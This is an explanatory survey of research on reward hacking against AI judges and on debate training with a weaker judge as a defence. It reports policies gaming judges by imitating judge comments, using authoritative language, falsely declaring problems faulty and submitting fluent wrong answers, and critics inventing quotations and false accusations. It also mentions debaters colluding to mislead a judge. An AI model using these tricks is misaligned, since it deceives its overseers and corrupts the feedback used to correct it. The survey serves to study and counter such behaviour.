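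Policies scored better with the gold judge when the judge used to train them reasoned for longer. A judge with 8 billion parameters that wrote about 43 tokens before each score led to severe reward hacking. One that wrote about 200 did better, and one that wrote nearly 1,000 did best. With a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores still fell, though less than with a judge of the same size that scored immediately. Longer reasoning also reduces the savings from using a copied judge. By default, the researchers used as much hardware to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

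### Limiting how far the policy moves

A common safeguard against reward hacking is a *KL penalty*. If $r(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$, the policy trains on

$$r(y) - \lambda\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy then loses reward for giving answers that the original policy would rarely have given.

Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of the KL penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the largest of their judges that scored immediately. The policies hacked the judge in much the same way at every strength. Gao and colleagues had also found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

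The penalty applies equally to helpful and harmful changes. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Take the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely answers, and suppose the worthless one scores 10 and the other 999 score 8. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the policy gives the worthless answer 75% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, that falls to 0.7%, but the penalty also limits real improvement. If another question had an answer worth 8 and one worth 7, training would multiply the odds of the better answer relative to the other by only 2.7, compared with 55 when $\lambda$ is 0.25.

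*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage a faulty judge can do but does not repair the judge. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty.

A very small KL divergence can allow a large false gain. Suppose training raises the chance of one answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.006, but if the judge scores that answer at 10,000, the average reward rises by about 10. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes the general problem, known as *catastrophic Goodhart*, which arises when extremely high scores are rare but not rare enough. The paper proposes a different measure of distance that prevents it. A judge that can give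 at most 9 points, like those of Liu and colleagues, cannot fail in this way.

Developers who do limit the divergence have to decide how much to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate this to the amount of data behind the judge. If the judge learned from $M$ comparisons and the divergence can be at most $K$, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

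$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The proof combines two limits. The first depends on $K$, because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate much on the best answers. The second depends on $\log M$, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and a policy can do no better on average than the best of those. Collecting 1,000,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 doubles $\log M$ but raises the second limit by only about 41%. Developers should therefore let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because the judge has no information to guide the policy beyond that.

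The formula was a very good fit for experiments that used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but a real judge learns general patterns, so the close fit is more informative than the proof alone.

Other methods try to keep the policy where the judge is accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that reward models are more accurate when small changes to the policy's weights have little effect on the reward. Favouring such policies in training worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments and prevented policies from hacking a language-model judge on mathematics tasks. Keeping the policy where a copied judge is accurate would not correct mistakes the copy shares with the gold judge.

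### Does the judge's quality or its lead matter more?

A judge might be hard to exploit because it is good at judging, or because it is much more capable than the policy. If it is hard to exploit only because of its lead in capability, any fixed judge becomes unsafe as policies improve. Kenton and colleagues have argued that reward hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the policy.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared the two explanations on school mathematics problems with known answers. Two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained against eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges were ordinary chat models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters rather than copies of a stronger judge. They read a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and had to say immediately whether the solution was right.

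None of the 12 combinations raised a policy's average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any stage. Meanwhile, the judges accepted more and more answers. When the smaller policy trained against a Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake somewhere. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

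Wang measured how badly a policy had fooled a judge by taking the wrong answers the judge would have rejected before training and calculating the share it now accepted. For example, if a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers before training and 40% after, the measure is 0.5.

Before running most of the experiments, Wang chose two pairs of judge-policy combinations for which the explanations made different predictions. In the first pair, a judge with 3 billion parameters had a larger lead over the small policy than a judge with 7 billion had over the larger policy. If the lead determined how long a judge lasted, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. But the measure reached 0.5 after about 26 steps for the first judge and 90 for the second. The second pair gave a similar result.

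By the end of training, policies tended to fool better judges less. Wang measured a judge's quality as the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The correlation between quality and the final level of fooling was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, the larger judge was also fooled less, but size did not predict fooling well across families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the final level was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

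Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers, to check whether a policy's accuracy had stayed flat because of the judge or because the training was too short or unsuitable. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no detectable improvement even with this reward, so the judges may not explain why it failed to improve. However, they do seem to explain why its accuracy fell, since it stayed at about 0.32 with the reward for correct answers but dropped to between 0.02 and 0.11 under the three weakest judges it trained with.

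Twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of judge quality from that of the judge's lead over the policy. With only two policies, the two quantities are nearly the same, and the difference between their correlations with the results is within the margin of error. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy, so the experiment does not test the case Kenton and colleagues worry about, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the policy. Wang also used no KL penalty and did not let the judges reason.

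### Which mistakes a policy finds

A judge's quality doesn't fully predict how much a policy will exploit it, because the policy can only exploit mistakes it comes across. For each known flaw in a judge, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy wrote the relevant kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. They called the product the flaw's *exposure*.

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 attempts. It accepts another kind 50% of the time, and the policy writes that one once in 100 attempts. With 256 answers per step, the judge rewards the first kind about once every 43 steps and the second about 1.3 times per step on average. Training will probably reinforce the second kind first, although the first looks worse when the judge is tested on its own.

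In the 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge, the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have identified that flaw in only six of the runs. Lyu and colleagues also compared a judge with the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in one of three.

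Exploitation happened only on problems that were hard for the policy. The training method compares each answer with a group of other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, an undeserved reward may be the only reward in the group, so it has a large effect. This is a concern because developers want amplified overseers mainly for hard tasks.

The policies in this experiment almost never produced the bad answers on their own, so the researchers first taught them to do so occasionally. Policies without this preparation did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. In a short run, a policy may therefore miss a single worthless answer among 1,000, as in the earlier example, if it rarely writes that answer. It is more likely to find the answer if it trains for longer or tries more varied answers. The gold scores of Liu and colleagues' policies rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

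Exposure predicts only which flaw a policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to another flaw that the judge accepted even more often.

### Wrong answers that convince several judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that using several judges was a poor defence on the same kind of school mathematics, even though a policy that exploits one judge's mistakes might not be able to exploit another's. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

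The accuracy was so low because Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning first. Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1 - A)f - Am \;\le\; 1 - A.$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore mislead developers by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 90% can do so by at most 10. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the difference was about nine points.

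Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. After training, a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of them, up from 57%. In one run, Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, and all three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When the policy was trained directly against the three judges, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in the training also accepted more. Several judges add little protection when they make the same mistakes, as with voting among copies of a model.

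To check that the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy hardly changed.

Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than adding judges. When told to work out the answer for itself, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, so if it had been working independently under the first instruction, it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted far more, which shows that the policy's answer was influencing its calculation.

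Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

Having the judge write its own solution first is a defence only if the judge can solve the problem, so it doesn't work when a judge can recognise a good answer but not produce one. In an experiment on computer programs, it helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion less reliable, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

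Having the judge compare an answer with its own also works only when answers are easy to compare. Two good essays may have nothing in common, so a judge cannot reject an essay for differing from its own. Zhou instead suggests having the judge commit to scoring criteria before it sees any answer. The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment did this, and the criteria did not prevent reward hacking. But the judge that applied them could not reason, so a reasoning judge with fixed criteria might still do better.

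### Judges that fall behind

A judge trained on answers from current models may be less reliable on answers from later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. They trained some judges on answers from weaker models, which solved 17–26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and others on answers from stronger models, which solved 42–50%.

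In tests of three judge models and three training methods, judges trained on weaker models' answers always did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead always improved accuracy on them, by up to 7.6 points, and usually left judges about as good on the weaker models' answers. Developers may not have to train a judge from scratch each time, because further training an existing judge on the stronger models' answers recovered at least half of the benefit. Judges also did worse on questions they had not trained on, in one case by about 10 points.

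These losses are moderate, but Singh and colleagues tested ordinary answers from stronger models, not answers optimised against the judges. Training pushes a policy towards answers that its judge overrates, so a fixed judge will probably become unreliable faster during training than in these tests.

The usual remedy is to pause training from time to time, collect fresh verdicts from the overseer on the policy's latest answers, and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages with a new judge for each, the final gold score rises by

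$$b\,d \log k.$$

In the earlier illustration, with $b = 0.4$ and $d$ about 4.5, using two judges instead of one would raise the gold score from 1.8 to about 3.0. This assumes that each new judge is as good as the first and that the distances add. The researchers expected the formula to fail if the stages became too short.

Fresh verdicts correct only the mistakes that the overseer can see. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge would have given the misleading answers high scores, and a new judge trained on those scores would have learned to do the same. The overseer has to become better at spotting such answers, for example by having a critic point out their flaws.

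## Debate training before a weaker judge

*Debate* is a training method in which a *generator* answers a question, a *critic* points out flaws in the answer, and a judge reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. The critic and the judge together form the amplified overseer, and the generator is the trained model.

The generator earns a reward when the judge accepts its answer, and the critic earns one when the judge rejects it. If the generator finds a new way to mislead the judge, the critic can earn more reward by learning to expose it. The overseer can therefore improve during training even though the judge never changes.

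*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate, with a person as the judge. Its argument drew on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single answer can settle questions in the class NP, where every correct answer has a short proof that the judge can check. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger.

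A proof that White can force a win from some position in a board game would have to cover every possible reply by Black. In a debate over whether White can force a win, one debater plays White and the other plays Black. If both play perfectly, the judge only has to see who wins that one game.

Models trained to debate do not play perfectly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a version of debate meant to stop dishonest players from hiding a flaw among difficult subclaims. This version favours honest play in theory, but the models learned to exploit weaknesses in their opponents or settled into exchanges with no useful content. Guan and Hou blame the training method more than the models' size, though models this small may also have been too weak to play well.

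### Better verdicts and better answers

Developers who train with debate usually deploy the generator alone, so users see its first answer without any critique. A more accurate judge then helps only if it leads to better answers.

Earlier experiments focused on the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The debaters argued over reading comprehension questions with two possible answers. The researchers assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the experiment could not test whether a model gets better at choosing its own answers.

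The two kinds of success can come apart. Suppose 70% of a generator's answers are correct, and compare three states its judge might be in:

| State of the judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 81% | 0.53 |
| Misled by the generator | 99% | 98% | 70% | 0.04 |
| Misled by the critic | 30% | 5% | 50% | 0.27 |

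The judge misled by the critic is wrong half the time, more often than the judge misled by the generator. But it still accepts correct answers six times as often as wrong ones, so the generator has a good incentive to answer correctly. The judge misled by the generator accepts almost everything, so it gives the generator hardly any incentive to answer correctly.

The last column is the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If $A$ is the share of answers that are correct, $J$ the share that the judge accepts, and $p_c$ and $p_w$ the shares of correct and wrong answers that it accepts, then

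$$\text{MCC} = (p_c - p_w)\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{J(1-J)}}.$$

The MCC therefore falls when the judge stops distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, whichever player is responsible.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts. The researchers used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They hid the correct answers from all the models and used them only to measure progress.

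The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and it played both the generator and the critic, with different prompts. Each debate had four steps:

1. The generator reasoned privately, then wrote a solution that ended in a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a critique. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
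3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Reinforcement learning then updated the policy in both roles, while the judge stayed fixed. The judge solved about 67% of the problems correctly on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

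For comparison, the researchers trained a single player, whose solutions went to the same judge without a critique. They also trained a model with a verifiable reward, calculated from the correct answers, to estimate the best result that the judge-based methods could hope for. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the single player, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the verifiable reward. With one more decimal place, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

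$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

This is the same measure as in weak-to-strong generalisation, with the single player in place of the weak teacher. The percentage is less certain than the improvement because the verifiable-reward figure comes from a single run, while the debate figure combines four runs and the single-player figure three. If the verifiable-reward model's true peak were 75.85%, the lower bound of its 95% interval, the same two-point improvement would be about 66% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

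The two-point gain is small, and the difference after accuracy peaked matters more. The single player's accuracy declined as training continued, while accuracy under debate stayed near its highest level. Developers with no correct answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would probably train the single player for too long.

Debate took more steps to reach its peak. The researchers had to quarter the learning rate to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions.

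### What happened to the judge

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the rewards rose, the same pattern of overoptimisation that Zhou and others have found. The single player learned to include comments in its solutions that were written as though by the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

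With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the judge kept working through solutions step by step. The generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty, but it did not learn the single player's other tricks. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording, such as whether a number had to be real, which won some votes but rarely a majority.

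Two simpler remedies made matters worse. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time. In the other, the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems alone. The single player exploited this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator answer the critic in a *rebuttal* helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy on new problems nearly matched that of ordinary debate before the normal judge. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

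The weakened judge with a rebuttal started at a lower MCC than the normal judge without one, but the MCC declined at about the same rate for both. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. Removing the judge's reasoning made it worse at judging and also put the policy further ahead of it, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the judge fail sooner. Wang's mathematics experiment raised the same question.

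The generator's first answer, the only part that developers would keep, became more accurate, but the debates did not become more honest. Before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when the debate included a rebuttal.

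### Learning to convince a judge

One reason policies learn to exploit judges so easily is that what they learn about earning votes carries over to new problems. The researchers repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. With the verifiable reward, accuracy rose quickly on the training problems but was much lower on new ones, as expected when a model has too few examples. With the judge's reward and no critic, the gap between training problems and new ones grew much less.

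Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems. A trick such as imitating the judge's voice may work on any question, while a fact about prime numbers helps with only some. If they are right, a policy that can fool the judge on only a few tasks may learn a trick from them and then use it everywhere. Removing the most easily exploited tasks from training might therefore do a disproportionate amount of good.

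In a separate test, the researchers left the generator unchanged and trained only the critic, using correct answers in its reward. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when its task was to persuade the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. A critic that can identify a wrong answer may therefore still fail to convince the judge.

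### Critics that exploit the judge

The good results depended on the word limits. In early runs without them, the critic's messages grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in such runs. The researchers think that in debate training with current models, the critic will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players.

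A critic has two advantages over the generator. It sees the solution before it writes, so it can attack the weakest point, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. Its reward also never depends on whether its criticism is true. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end of training, it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic prompted to argue against every solution.

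The same pressure overrode the researchers' instructions to give wrong answers. The generator followed them at first, and once wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, since a model can abandon an instruction in a prompt more easily than a goal it has learned.

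Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because they discard the critic after training. They compare it to a lawyer who must make the strongest case whatever the facts, and they want the generator's solution to be convincing enough to withstand that criticism. But false criticism still changes the rewards that train the generator. If the critic can make a correct but intricate proof look wrong more easily than a neat false one, training will favour the false proof.

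Word limits also make subtle errors harder to expose. If an error takes more than 150 words to explain, the critic has to leave it out or describe it badly, and the generator can be rewarded despite a mistake that the critic found.

Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Two models that already share a harmful goal could cooperate to mislead the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore recommend starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to do this, and expect the opposing rewards to discourage such cooperation from developing.

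### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a mixed result. Wells's team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. One judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and another was the same Qwen model as the debaters. Some debates ended after a single critique, while in others the generator replied and the critic spoke again.

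With the Llama judge, training by debate produced better answers than training without a critic, though not as good as those from training on correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods gave similar results, because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The judge became less accurate in the longer debates even as the answers improved. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge began to reject many more correct answers, and the Qwen judge did the same more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. Sometimes it approved the solution in its first turn and condemned it in its last, when the generator could no longer reply.

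The answers could still improve because correct ones were still rewarded more than wrong ones on average, as in the last row of the first table. But these results come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate prompts than into the single-player prompts, so the comparison may favor debate.

The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
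|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the policy at the start | Nearly solved, until the researchers shortened the model's reasoning |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama with 8 billion parameters, or the debaters' own model |
| Length of a critique | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic in the main runs, generator with a rebuttal | Critic |
| What the critic gains from | Rejection of the answer | Rejection of the answer |
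| Judge during training | MCC stable for much longer than without a critic | More and more correct answers rejected |
| Generator's answers | Improved, then stayed near their peak | Improved |

The critic had essentially the same incentive in both experiments. This explains why both groups saw critics make false accusations, but it cannot explain why the judge remained reliable in only one experiment.

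Critique length is the best-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw the judge fail in their own set-up when they did not limit it. In the other experiment, the critic could write several times 150 words. The judge's strength probably mattered too. The critic became much more dishonest when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, and the Llama judge failed faster than the Qwen one.

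The critic speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, since it also did so in DeepMind's main runs. Speaking last may be more dangerous when the critic has two turns, because it can save an accusation for the end. The weakened judge did better when the generator had the final turn, but the researchers did not test letting the critic speak again after that.

An honest critic can win few debates on easy problems, because most of the generator's answers are correct. Without misleading the judge, it can win at most 10% of debates when 90% of the answers are correct, and at most 30% when 70% are. Kenton and colleagues emphasise this difference, and think it led Wells and colleagues to limit the model's reasoning artificially. Nobody has run the same models on easy and hard problems to measure how much this difference matters.

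Other rules might reduce the critic's reward for bluffing. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic when the generator can show that a criticism is false, or having both players write their closing statements at the same time. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic has to name one test that it expects the answer to fail. An outside program runs the test, and the critic earns a reward only if the answer fails. This removes the reward for false accusations, but it requires a checker that nobody can persuade.

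*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that cooperating debaters can sometimes teach a learner better than opposing debaters can. It also finds that small errors in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately, which is a concern for any method that relies on a weak judge.

### Does the critic need training?

If a critic helps mainly by giving the judge a second view, an ordinary model with a suitable prompt might do as well as one trained to win. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any models. They used best-of-n sampling as a substitute for reinforcement learning because it let them apply different amounts of optimisation to each player.

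For each question, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model judged them. To optimise the critic, the researchers favoured the critiques that most reduced the judge's confidence in a solution. To optimise the generator, they favoured the solutions that kept the judge's confidence high despite the critiques. They then checked how often those solutions were correct. Each question took more than 50,000 calls to Claude and cost about $500, so the main tests covered only 28 questions.

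On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall while the judge's approval rose. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Optimising the critic made almost no further difference on these problems or on the other two kinds of task, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. The researchers also gave the generator as much extra text for reasoning as the debate would have used. This helped less than debate on programming and the puzzles but more on the proofs.

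An optimised critic helped on half of the ten programming questions, mainly by finding a case in which the program failed. In one question, the program used a formula for the average length of a random walk on a star-shaped network. A typical critic tried several small cases and wrongly reported that the formula fitted all of them. The best critic found that the formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours, but it calculated the correct value as 4. The correct value is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return and on average three more to reach the second. The critic was right to reject the formula, but the judge was completely convinced by its argument and missed the arithmetic error.

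These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in early tests that a fixed critic was no better than no critic and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. One possible reason is that best-of-n sampling treats each question separately, so the generator never learns a trick that works on all of them. Reinforcement learning does teach such tricks, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to them. Arcadia Alignment also averaged the judge's confidence over many critiques of each solution, and according to a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit came from this averaging. A single critique from a fixed critic, as in an ordinary training run, may be much less reliable.

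### When a judge benefits from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict whether a critic will help. Their critic could agree with the answer, and they did no training. They found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

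Their first tests used five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and debate helped three of the pairs. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics. The table compares judges given only the answer with judges also given the critic's opening statement. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers.

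| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | With critique |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
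| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The critique clearly helped in four of the eight cases. Elasky and colleagues count five because they compare debate with a generator that also argues for its answer at length. This extra argument lowered the gpt-oss judge's score on mathematics from 0.75 to 0.68, so a critic could appear to help there just by reversing that drop. The comparison in the table is closer to ordinary training with an AI judge.

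The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. This helps in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found a benefit from them only with their weakened judge, so a rebuttal may be worth adding only when the judge cannot assess the first critique on its own.

Having a critic can also lead a judge to check answers less often itself. In the programming tests, the gpt-oss judge checked the answer itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in 16–31% of those it reached with one. Even the stronger Qwen judge relied heavily on its critic. Its recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference arises because critics tend to fail on harder problems, but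 Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just approve the critic's verdict.

The judge's habit of trusting the critic does little harm when the critic is usually right and has no reason to lie, but a critic trained to win gains from every rejection. One reader objected that a critic free to agree assists the judge rather than opposing it, and that oversight research needs to test a critic that opposes. Elasky and colleagues plan to train models under both arrangements. Developers can measure both conditions before training, but training could change the result, since a critic that passes the test at the start may later learn to mislead.

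### Tasks without a correct answer

All the training experiments with large models used mathematics, because it let researchers measure what the judge missed. Debate would be more useful to developers for tasks such as planning research or summarising a long document, where nobody has a list of correct answers.

A mathematical solution has one final answer, and a false criticism of it makes a claim that a careful judge can check. Most research proposals have some real weakness, so a critic can say something true and the judge has to decide how much it matters. The mathematics experiments did not test that judgment. They also did not directly reward good reasoning, since the judge had to rule only on the final answer.

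The hidden answers also helped the researchers design the game, because they could see accuracy collapse when critiques were unlimited. Kenton and colleagues got similar results with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, so the exact number may not matter much in mathematics. On an open-ended task, developers would have to choose a limit without knowing whether the critic was exposing errors or inventing them.

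Studies of finished debates on other subjects have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, but did not improve when they heard from a single advocate. AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

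People can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a carefully placed first impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so rhetoric that hasn't been selected this way might have a smaller effect. Training could produce a larger effect, because a policy would have thousands of attempts from which to learn what works.

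Even these questions had correct answers. For tasks without correct answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training against a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. This independent judge might be harder to mislead than Liu and colleagues' gold judge, which also supplied the training judge's labels, but people would still need to read a sample of the answers to check whether it is.
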